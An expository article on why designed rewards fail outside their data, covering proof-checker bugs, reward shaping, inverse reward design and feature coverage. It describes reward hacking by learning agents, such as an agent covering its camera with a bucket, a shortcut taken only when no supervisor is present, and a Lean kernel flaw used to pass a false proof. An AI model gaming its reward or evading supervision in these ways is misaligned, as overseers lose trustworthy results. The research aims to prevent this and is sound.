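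Even reading the statement can be hard. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

Even a formal statement that matches the intended theorem may capture only part of what a designer wants. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a designer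 who wanted the written argument checked would have rewarded a different proof of it.

The kernel can also have a bug. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to a missing check. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it discarded some of the definition's parameters before examining them. Someone could put an invalid expression in those parameters and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug.

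Lean's developers fixed the kernel within about an hour of the bug report. People then disagreed about whether a second checker adds much safety. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI model had found more mistakes in the Lean kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Lean now ships with four additional checkers, one of which has a machine-checked proof of consistency. The compiler that builds that checker could still have errors, so the developers wrote a second version in another programming language.

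Such bugs are more dangerous when the checker determines the reward, because training favours whatever the checker accepts. The Collatz exploit sent an unusual definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have rejected it. An unusual construction like this is a reason to run more checkers on the proof, but if they all accept the proof, its being unusual is no reason to lower the reward.

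### Extra rewards that leave the ranking unchanged

A reward given only for finishing a proof or winning a game gives an agent nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. Most measures of progress only correlate with success, so adding them can make a correct reward incorrect.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who has to pass four places in order. Each move between places loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move forward along the way. Riding forward and back again now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so another round trip is always better than finishing. Similarly, in 1998 a simulated cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point because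 its designers rewarded riding towards the goal and did not penalise riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where R is the original reward and γ the discount factor. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra terms are

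[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every later potential cancels in the same way, except the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms vanishes as the run gets longer, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds whatever the environment's dynamics are and wherever runs begin. Since any state can be the starting state, every policy's value at a state s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the ranking of policies at s does not change, even if nobody has ever visited s.

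With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the four places, and 9 at the goal, the cyclist gets the same 3 points for each move forward but loses 3 for each move back. A round trip then totals −2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

Comparing rewards step by step can still make a shaped reward look doubtful. Suppose the potentials are ten times as large, and the base policy makes five moves forward, two back and one into the goal. The shaped and original rewards have a correlation of only 0.75 on those eight moves. The penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues would discourage the agent from departing from the base policy, even though the two rewards rank every policy identically.

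Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. The guarantee can fail if every run stops after a fixed number of steps, because Φ(s_T) does not vanish and the agent can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Giving all final states a potential of zero prevents this. The potential must also stay fixed, because the two terms no longer cancel if Φ(s₁) changes between the agent's arrival and departure. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that the classical guarantee covers potentials that do not change with time, whereas many current systems revise their extra rewards during training.

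Shaping preserves the ranking of policies under R, even if that ranking is wrong. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a grid version of the boat race in which the boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. It can earn as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow as by going round the track. With a potential-based reward, the boat would lose the 3 points whenever it reversed. But without discounting, that reward would also add up to zero over a full lap, since the boat ends where it began. The reward for laps therefore has to come from R, and the designer has to get that part right separately.

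### A correct formula with a faulty sensor

A reward formula can express the goal exactly and still have false inputs. In the tomato-watering world of Leike and colleagues, an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent steps into the cell with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered, so the agent collects the maximum reward by staying there.

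If all the tomatoes are wet when the agent enters the bucket, about 22% are still wet after 50 steps and 5% after 100, the length of a full run. The reward stays at its maximum throughout. Counting watered tomatoes was the right formula for any arrangement of plants, but the count was based on what the agent saw.

Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that using the bucket is not a clever solution like turning on a sprinkler that waters everything. The reward does not distinguish the two. The paper describes a proposal to let agents learn about the reward in a state from several sources, including observations made in other states, so that they can detect a corrupted source when its evidence conflicts with the rest. For example, a designer could put moisture probes in the soil, out of the agent's reach, and compare their readings with the camera's.

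### The cost of staying close to a safe policy

Staying near a safe reference policy would keep the agent away from the bucket, but it can also keep the agent from watering well. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) measured this conflict in four gridworlds, including the tomato world. In Box Moving, a cell gives a false bonus that distracts the agent from pushing a box upwards. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut is punished only while a supervisor is present. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks earn more reward than diamonds.

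In each world they trained three policies. The *intended* policy learned from the true reward, and the *hacking* policy learned from the designed reward. The *frozen* policy learned in a version of the world with no opportunity to hack, and then stopped learning. They scored each policy by its designed return minus λ times the divergence of its occupancy from the frozen policy's, and checked whether any positive λ gave the intended policy the highest score.

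Write J_I, J_H and J_F for the designed returns of the intended, hacking and frozen policies, and D_I and D_H for the divergences of the first two from the frozen one. The frozen policy has no divergence from itself, so the intended policy beats it only if J_I − λD_I > J_F, which means

λ < (J_I − J_F) / D_I

A stronger penalty would make it better to change nothing. The intended policy beats the hacking one if J_I − λD_I > J_H − λD_H. When the hacking policy is further from the frozen one, this means

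λ > (J_H − J_I) / (D_H − D_I)

With a weaker penalty, the hacking policy would still rank first. (The paper misprints this second condition with "<". The inequality it follows from gives ">".) If the hacking policy is closer to the frozen one and earns more designed reward, no positive λ will stop it from ranking first.

Suppose the designed returns are 10 for the frozen policy, 20 for the intended policy and 40 for the hack, and the divergences are 2 for the intended policy and 5 for the hack. For the intended policy to score highest, λ must be below 5 and above 6.7, which is impossible. If the hack's divergence were 8, any λ between 3.3 and 5 would work. When the hack has the highest designed return, a suitable λ exists only if the intended policy gains more designed reward over the frozen policy per unit of divergence than the hack does. Here the intended policy gains 10/2 = 5 per unit,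 while the hack gains 30/5 = 6 at a divergence of 5 and 30/8 = 3.75 at a divergence of 8.

The table gives the percentage of ten independent training runs (seeds) in which at least one value of λ worked. Soft-Q policies choose actions at random, favoring those with higher estimated value. The ε-greedy policies choose a random action with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value.

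| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft-Q | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With soft-Q policies, no penalty strength worked in three of the four worlds. Even where the table shows success, different seeds may need different values of λ, and a designer would have to find those values without knowing the true reward.

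The result depends on how the policies choose actions, as the changes between rows show. It also depends on the reference, which in each run was a single frozen policy trained where the hack did not exist. A better reference would have been closer to the intended policy. Laidlaw and colleagues got good results in their own tomato world with a base policy that was already nearly optimal. The test also compares only three finished policies, so it doesn't show whether a penalised agent could find a fourth that improves on the frozen one without hacking. Finally, the grids are small, so these results are weak evidence of how often the conflict arises in large systems.

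Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on whether a reward can stay correct beyond its data. Opryshko and colleagues fitted a reward model to early data that contained no hacking, froze it, and let the agent keep learning from its predictions. In three of their seven tasks, simulated robots received false bonuses under conditions that the random movement in the early data rarely met. In all three, and in five of the seven tasks overall, policies trained on the frozen reward model did about as well as those trained on the true reward. Freezing the policy too gave much worse results on the robot tasks. But in Absent Supervisor the frozen reward model led to hacking, and in one run with a four-legged robot the agent exploited errors in the model until its true performance collapsed.

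Modification-Considering Value Learning filters the experiences an agent learns from. When a new experience looks suspicious, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and one without, then scores both with the agent's current estimate of return. It discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. Without a penalty for distance, the agent performed about as well in all seven tasks as one trained on the true reward. In the tomato world, this required a model of the environment that tracked the real state of the plants. The method also needs early data without hacking, and it would not correct the agent's behavior in the boat race if the agent had already learned to value the points.

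### Questions to ask about a reward

A designer should first ask whether the score could be high and the goal unmet even if every measurement were accurate. In a boat-racing game, a boat can score highly without finishing the race, so the score is only a correlate of the goal, whereas checkmate in chess is always a win. If the designer can describe even one case where a high score misses the goal, the reward needs separate evidence that it tracks the goal wherever training might make that case common.

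If the answer is no, the next questions are where the measurements come from and whether the agent can change them. The formula for counting tomatoes was correct, but the agent could block the view that supplied its input. For a formal proof, the corresponding questions are who has read the statement and its definitions, apart from the model that wrote them, and how many independent checkers have accepted the proof.

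If a reward includes bonuses for progress, the designer can test whether they come from a potential. When later rewards count in full, the designer can add up the bonuses along a path that returns to its starting state. Any total other than zero means the bonuses do not come from a potential, and a positive total means the agent can collect more of them by repeating the loop, as the cyclist did. When later rewards are discounted, the designer can instead compare two paths of equal length between the same two states. Bonuses that come from a potential have the same discounted total on both.

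Finally, the usefulness of a distance penalty depends on how much good behaviour differs from the reference policy. If doing the task well requires a larger change from that policy than exploiting the reward does, the penalty will discourage the improvement more than the exploit. The designer then gains more by correcting the formula or protecting the sensor than by increasing the penalty.

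## Measuring coverage of the features the reward depends on

Most designed rewards add up scores for several properties of a situation, such as the terrain under a robot and the length of its route. A situation can therefore be new even though everything the reward depends on is familiar, as when a robot faces a new map that contains only familiar terrain, such as grass and dirt. This suggests an alternative to data support, which is to trust the reward where its *reward-relevant features*, the properties on which the true reward depends, varied in the needed combinations when the designer wrote it. This approach doesn't require whole situations to recur, but someone has to list the features.

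### Uncertainty in the linear case

The calculation is simplest when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, wᵀφ, where φ lists a situation's feature values and w lists the unknown weights. Suppose someone has judged the true reward of n situations with features φ₁ to φₙ, each time with some random error. The remaining uncertainty about the reward of a situation with features φ is

u(φ) = √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), with Λ = I + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ

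where I is the identity matrix. If each weight starts with an independent normal distribution of standard deviation 1, and so does each error of judgement, then u is the standard deviation of what is still unknown about the reward.

If three features mark dirt, grass and lava, a dirt cell is (1, 0, 0). After judgements of 70 dirt cells, 30 grass cells and no lava cells, Λ has 71, 31 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is 1/√71 ≈ 0.12 for dirt, 1/√31 ≈ 0.18 for grass and 1 for lava. A count-based penalty of 1/√(N + 1) would give the same numbers if N counted judgements of each terrain type instead of visits to each cell.

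A grid of 100 cells has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible arrangements of dirt and grass, and a record of whole maps could contain almost none of them. But the formula gives every dirt cell 0.12 and every grass cell 0.18 whatever the arrangement, so it scores a new map made of familiar terrain as known.

The formula also detects some new combinations. Suppose two sensors both read 1 in each of 100 judged cases. Then Λ has 101 in both diagonal entries and 100 in the other two. A new case where both sensors read 1 scores 0.10, but one where they read 1 and −1 scores 1.41. This is because the judged cases give information about the sum of the two weights but none about their difference. Separate counts for the two sensors would have missed this, since each had already read 1 a hundred times.

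All these figures assume that someone judged the true reward in each case. A designer who draws a map with 70 dirt cells and writes −1 for dirt has not made 70 such judgements. Usually, the designer has watched the robot on the map and approved its behaviour.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse reward design* is a way to work out what that approval reveals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces, as scored by the true reward, in the environment the designer has in mind. If w is the list of true weights, then

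P(designed reward | w, designer's map) ∝ exp( β · wᵀφ̃ )

Here φ̃ is the average of the total features the robot collects per run when it follows the designed reward on the designer's map. β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer writes rewards at random, and as β grows the designer settles on the rewards that produce the best behaviour.

Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over true rewards:

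P(w | designed reward, designer's map) ∝ P(w) · exp( β · wᵀφ̃ ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights before anyone sees the designed reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written. Without dividing by Z(w), a true reward that gives every route a high return would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

The six-cell world is small enough to work this out by hand. On the designer's map, the middle cell is grass, and the designed reward sends the robot along the detour over three dirt cells. Suppose half of the rewards the designer might have written lead to the detour and half to the direct route, and β is 1. Suppose also that four true rewards are equally likely beforehand, all giving 10 for the target and −1 for dirt. The last two columns show what each true reward would give on a new map with lava in the middle cell.

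| Candidate true reward | Grass | Lava | Probability afterwards | Return of direct route | Return of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −4 | 0 | 32.6% | 10 | 7 |
| Lava is ruinous | −4 | −100 | 32.6% | −90 | 7 |
| Lava is valuable | −4 | +100 | 32.6% | 110 | 7 |
| Grass is harmless | 0 | 0 | 2.1% | 10 | 7 |

If grass were harmless, the direct route would have returned 10 on the designer's map and the detour 7, so a competent designer would probably have written a different reward. The other three candidates differ only in the weight of lava, which could not affect behaviour on that map, so they stay equally likely.

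Computing Z(w) takes a lot of computation on realistic problems, because it requires solving a planning problem for each reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a sample of the possible rewards instead of all of them. The other treats the designed reward as if it were roughly β demonstrations of good behaviour with features φ̃, and applies an existing method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

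### Planning for the worst case

To choose a route from a distribution over rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from it and pick the route whose worst return across the sample is highest. The worst case is −90 for the direct route and 7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If it averaged the candidates, it would cross the lava, because the average weight of lava in the table is 0, the same value the designer wrote, and the direct route would have an expected return of 10.

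Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding a constant to all the returns under one candidate reward can change the robot's choice, even though it doesn't change which route that candidate favours. Suppose route 1 returns 8 under candidate X and 3 under candidate Y, while route 2 returns 2 and 4. The worst cases are 3 and 2, so the robot takes route 1. If returns are measured relative to route 2, route 1 scores 6 and −1, and route 2 scores 0 and 0. The worst cases are then −1 and 0, so the robot takes route 2.

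Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. When the reference is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. When the reference is the features collected on the designer's map, the robot tries to reproduce the features it would have encountered there. The third option compares each route with the other available routes. The reference based on the designer's map worked best in their trials, which they attributed to the test maps being similar to that map.

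They also found it safer to use the worst candidate reward at each step than to choose one for the whole route. If a route crosses several kinds of new terrain, choosing once shows the full danger only if a single sampled candidate rates all of them badly. Choosing at each step allows a different candidate to rate each kind badly, though it makes the robot more cautious.

### Results in Lavaland

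Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a robot entered lava when it took the designed reward literally and when it used inverse reward design with worst-case planning. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps had 5% lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, and only the weight was uncertain. In another, it had two sensors that agreed on the designer's map. On the test map, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the second, so a robot that relied on the second sensor headed for the lava. Inverse reward design reduced how many runs entered lava in both versions. With two sensors, the robot went to the target that registered as such on both. This is consistent with the linear calculation, which gave the disagreement a score of 1.41.

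The harder versions had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain. The intended reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. The average readings of three terrains span at most three of the 50 dimensions, so many other formulas would give these terrains the same average rewards but give lava a different one. Some of those formulas penalise lava heavily, so worst-case planning kept the robot away from it. The results were essentially as good as in the versions with ready-made features.

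In the other version, the designer trained a classifier on the three known terrains and attached the rewards to its output. Every method did worse. The classifier had to label each lava cell as one of the known terrains, and a single cell labelled "target" is enough to attract a robot that takes the reward literally. If a map has five lava cells and each independently has a one-in-three chance of that label, the chance of at least one is 87%. Inverse reward design also did worse because it made its inferences from the classifier's output, which had lost much of the information that distinguished lava from the known terrains.

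This comparison is more informative for judging a reward than the successes with ready-made features. Uncertainty calculated from a classifier's labels can miss novelty that the raw measurements would reveal. Keeping the raw measurements to check for unfamiliarity takes little effort, even if the reward uses only the labels.

### Covering combinations of features

Software testers use a simpler measure, which needs no weights. They list the possible values of each feature and count the pairs of values that occur together:

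pair coverage = pairs that occur in the data / pairs that could occur

*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, adapts combinatorial coverage to machine-learning data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where some of them work, is developing the measure for autonomous systems. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2016) describes it as a way to find rare cases that may lead to failures.

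Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give a small example using an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl. Each animal is described by whether it has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. Three features with two values each allow 12 pairs of values, of which 10 occur in the data. The two missing pairs are having hair without bearing live young and living in the ocean without bearing live young. A platypus has hair and lays eggs, so it would be a new combination of familiar features.

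Pair coverage can be a better guide than the amount of data to how well a classifier will work on new data. In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues trained classifiers to detect aeroplanes in satellite pictures, using 21,151 pictures from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. They described each picture by the average and spread of its colours. Of 72 possible pairs of a label (plane or no plane) and a colour value, the southern set contained 60 and the smaller northern set 67. Eight pairs occurred only in the north and one only in the south. The classifier trained on southern pictures fell from 98% accuracy to 92% on northern ones, while the one trained on northern pictures lost no accuracy on southern ones.

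Ahamed and colleagues then added northern pictures to the southern training set. Accuracy rose to 96.5% with 395 pictures chosen because they contained feature combinations missing from the training set, here including combinations of four features, compared with 94.9% with 395 random pictures. Part of that advantage may arise because pictures added to the training set were removed from the test set, so choosing the unfamiliar ones also made the remaining test easier.

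A learned model may need to see a combination more than once. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that models learn from repetition, whereas a single test can reveal a fault in ordinary software if it contains the combination that triggers the fault. A written reward formula is like ordinary software in this respect, so checking a combination carefully once can expose an error that depends only on that combination.

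The measure therefore takes a designer little work. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations but only 180 pairs of values, and six well-chosen situations can contain all 180. The designer can construct those situations, compute the reward of each and compare it with their own judgement. They can still miss errors that depend on three features at once, because six situations cannot contain all 960 triples of values.

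The count of pairs and the linear formula give different results for features that varied only separately. For example, *Reward splintering for AI design*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical AI system that works as both a police officer and a social worker, with rewards for enforcing the law and for making people happy. Its training included cases involving each goal but none involving both, so that training doesn't determine what the system should do when the goals conflict.

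Suppose there were 100 judged cases of each kind, and write 1 for success and −1 for failure. The linear formula gives a case with a happy person and a broken law an uncertainty of only 0.14, because it assumes that the two effects add up. Pair coverage marks the same case as missing. If the designer has reason to believe that effects add up, as they may for the penalty for crossing several cells, the linear formula avoids needless warnings. Otherwise, the designer should also check pair coverage.

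### Features missing from the list

The linear formula can assign lava low uncertainty when the feature list omits it. If the only features are dirt and grass, a lava cell is (0, 0) and its uncertainty is exactly 0, lower than that of dirt. Adding a constant feature that equals 1 in every cell makes the lava cell (1, 0, 0) and raises its uncertainty to 0.58, against about 0.12 for dirt. This works only because lava registers as neither dirt nor grass. If a sensor reports lava as dirt, the cell gets the same uncertainty as any other dirt cell.

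Experiments with handwritten digits show how much can depend on one feature. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether that digit has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and where it falls in a second network's representation. They counted an image as covered if every pair of its feature values had occurred together in the upright digits.

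| Rotation | Share of images covered | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 98% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 83% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 68% | 21% | 9% |

The classifier made more errors on uncovered images than on covered ones at every angle, so coverage was informative. But it still got about half of the covered images wrong at 45° and four fifths at 90°. When Cody and colleagues left out the feature from the second network, coverage no longer correlated with error, because the other features hardly change when a digit is rotated. Someone who measured coverage with only those features would have found it nearly complete while the classifier was failing.

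Lanus and Freeman warn that irrelevant features distort coverage as well as missing ones do, so adding every conceivable feature is no solution. If the list includes the time on a computer's clock, for example, every new situation contains an unseen value. They describe testing which features matter by removing one combination of values from the training data, training a new model, and comparing its accuracy on images with and without that combination. For aeroplanes in satellite images, resolution, landscape and time of day affected both precision and recall, the season affected only recall, and the highest viewing angle affected neither.

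A designer can test a reward in a similar way by changing one property of a situation at a time and asking whether the right score would change. This test covers only properties that someone has thought of. Raw measurements can partly fill the gap, as in the hidden-terrain version of Lavaland. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if a robot represented terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match the true reward. Every candidate that inverse reward design considers would then be wrong.

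### Features that change their meaning

A feature can also stay on the list but stop measuring what the designer cared about. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this *model splintering*. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he defines it as the breakdown of the features or concepts underlying a goal or reward function.

*Immobile AI makes a move* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates the problem for coverage with a thought experiment. An agent that cannot move earns reward for using a laser to shift black cubes to the bottom right of its field of view, where another agent collects them. Later it gains the ability to walk and turn, so it can bring a cube to the bottom right of its view by turning its head, without delivering the cube. The feature "cube at bottom right" takes the same value as in training, so a measure based on that feature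 would show full coverage.

Including the agent's gaze direction would reveal the new combination, but the gaze never varied in training, so nobody had a reason to record it. The designer can look for such cases by asking which conditions stayed constant throughout the design phase and which of those the agent will be able to change. Here, those are its position and gaze direction.

When the features that come apart are both on the list, a system can detect the split itself. In another example in *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI system earns reward when people click a button saying they are happy with a conversation. In the training data those people also smiled, so a reward for smiles would fit almost as well. Outside training, a smiling person may leave without clicking and a bored one may click at random. The post measures the conflict between such candidates as

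the average, over candidates, of the best score achievable under each − the best score achievable under their average

Each candidate's weight in these averages depends on how simple it is and how well it fits the training data. Suppose clicks and smiles have equal weight. If one policy scores 10 on both, both terms are 10 and the conflict is 0. Now suppose instead that one policy scores 10 on clicks and 0 on smiles, another does the reverse, and a third scores 6 on each. The terms are then 10 and 6, and the conflict is 4. The system could then become cautious or ask for advice. This measure catches the split between clicks and smiles but would miss the moving agent, unless the system had inferred that its reward might concern the cube's place in the room.

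### Covered features with wrong weights

Even a complete list of stable features doesn't show whether the weights are right. The linear formula for uncertainty uses only feature values, so grass has an uncertainty of 0.18 whether the designer gave it a weight of −4 or +4. That figure describes how much careful judgements of those cells would have revealed about the weights, so it doesn't support a reward formula that nobody checked against them.

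Inverse reward design is stricter, since it learns about a weight only from choices that depended on it. On the six-cell map, the detour is better whenever the weight on grass is below −3, so a true weight of −40 would have led to the same behaviour as −4. A weight of −40 also makes the designer's choice more probable, at almost 100% compared with 73%, because a mistake would have lost more reward. But the two weights lead to different routes on a map where the detour crosses six dirt cells. With −4, the direct route returns 6 and the detour 4, while with −40 the direct route returns −30. If the designer watches the robot cross the grass there and approves, that practically rules out −40.

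A feature can vary among the options and still leave no evidence about its weight. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a designer named Alice, who adjusts a reward for price and stopovers until her assistant picks the right flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant has never wrongly picked one. The list included an overnight flight, but the best choice didn't depend on how much she disliked it. Given a different list later, the assistant buys an overnight flight she would have rejected.

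Mindermann and colleagues have Alice choose between two rewards that would select different second-rate flights, one overnight for $6 and one by day for $8. She chooses the second, which shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. In tests with simulated designers, asking such questions about small sets of rewards gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, after as few as five questions. Questions about simple weighted sums were enough to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. This partly answers the worry about features whose effects do not simply add together, though the simulated designers answered according to the same model of human error that the method assumed.

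That model is open to doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a designer's mistakes as random and independent, and say that systematic mistakes would need a different model. If a designer always overlooked the same thing, the method would assign high confidence to a conclusion about something nobody considered. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes instead that the designed reward does not depend on the environment once the true reward is fixed. If that is how the designer worked, knowing the designer's map does not help interpret the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumption that the designed reward does depend on the environment fits teams that adjust a reward until the behaviour looks right, as the teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues did. It fits a formula copied from elsewhere much less well.

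### The cost of avoiding whatever is new

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar features whether they would turn out to be good or bad. In the table of candidates, lava was as likely to be worth 100 as −100, and the robot avoided it because of the possible −100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

Avoiding every situation with an unseen feature value restricts a planner more as the number of features grows. If a situation has 100 features and each has an independent 1% chance of taking an unseen value, about 63% of situations contain at least one, and a planner that avoids them all will do very little.

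Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, observed this in a grid of 144 cells. While the robot was still unsure of the reward, two of the more cautious planners kept it close to its starting point, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". The best of the four planners was a mildly cautious one that subtracted the variance of the reward from its average, but it still gave up a lot of reward until the robot had nearly identified the true reward function.

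A robot loses less by being cautious if the caution is temporary. Liampas also introduced new features in stages and let a simulated designer answer questions about each batch of environments. The robot needed about 40 updates to reach the best behaviour, compared with at most 30 when all features were present from the start. In the meantime, the cautious planner roughly halved the variance of its reward. Asking the designer about new environments therefore removes much of the objection to caution, provided that the designer can recognise what matters in them.

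### Larger systems and language models

Most of these results come from small grids and lists of flights. In a 2021 comment on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Active Inverse Reward Design*, reported that an attempt at the Center for Human-Compatible AI to scale up inverse reward design had "proved challenging to get working". Adam Gleave, another co-author, replied that Bayesian methods that learn from demonstrations or comparisons share the method's main advantage here, an explicit distribution over possible rewards.

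More recent work keeps the linear features but drops the model of the designer. In the max-min method of Liu and colleagues, an opponent picks the true reward and can make it as low as it likes at state-action pairs the base policy never visits. A second version requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features. To lower the reward of an unvisited dirt cell, the opponent must then change the weight of dirt, which also changes the reward of every dirt cell the base policy visits. This constraint gives some protection when familiar features appear in new arrangements, but none when a feature never occurred under the base policy.

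Liu and colleagues found that the linear version had better worst-case returns than ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The linear version also produces a short list of weights for the worst-case reward. A designer can use these weights to see which features would do the most damage if weighted wrongly, and check those first.

For language models, Yu, Wu and Block use a similar argument to justify their novelty penalty. Many reward models consist of a language model with a linear layer on top, so the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last internal representation. Yu, Wu and Block assume that the true reward depends only on certain familiar directions in this representation, and that the reward model errs only in the others. Under these assumptions, an answer that stays within the familiar directions receives the correct reward, and penalising movement in the others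 is enough to prevent reward hacking.

The assumption rules out the errors that feature coverage cannot detect. Suppose familiar answers vary widely in length and the reward overrates long ones. Coverage of length is then good even though its weight is wrong, so a penalty for novelty does not correct the error. Finding it requires comparing answers of equal quality but different length.

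## Finding out which situations the designer considered

A list of features shows what a reward responds to, but not which cases its designer had in mind when setting the weights. Someone who penalizes a robot for driving on grass, for example, usually thinks of a few maps and checks the robot's route on those. This suggests trusting the reward in the situations and for the properties that the designer considered when writing or checking it, which we can call the *designer's attention*.

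A designer may consider situations that lack data support and overlook situations that have it. In the six-cell world, the designer considered the grass, although the robot on the detour never entered it. A log of a million miles of driving covers many situations that nobody on the team has looked at.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The argument for this criterion treats a reward as a statement its designer made with certain cases in mind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that a reward may match what people value in the situations its designer considered but not in others. They compare a reward to a contract in which one party pays another to do something. A *complete contingent contract* would fix the payment for every action in every state of the world, just as a reward function fixes a number for every state and action. Economists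 and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can rarely write such a contract.

Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. Law and custom fill such gaps with *implied terms* that both parties would have accepted. A training algorithm adds no such terms, so if the reward is given for delivering 100 pounds of peas, an agent can earn it with rotten ones.

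Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why contracts have gaps and match most of them to reasons why rewards are wrong. A designer may fail to think of a case. But a designer may also decide that a case isn't worth the engineering time, know what is wanted but have no workable way to reward it, or leave the case for a later revision. The reward is then wrong in a case the designer did consider. If the designer of a delivery robot notes "icy pavements: next version", the designer has considered icy pavements, but nobody should trust the reward on them. A useful record therefore has to show both whether the designer thought of a case and whether the designer settled how to reward it.

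### Keeping a record

Designers leave several kinds of evidence about what they considered, and each has its own gaps.

| Record | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments the designer tested | The maps, layouts or prompts in use during design | Details that nobody examined |
| Behaviour the designer watched | The runs behind an approval | Anything the display leaves out, such as contact force |
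| Written or spoken notes | Reasons, worries and known gaps | Assumptions too familiar to mention |
| Answers to direct questions | A verdict on a particular case | Cases that nobody asks about |

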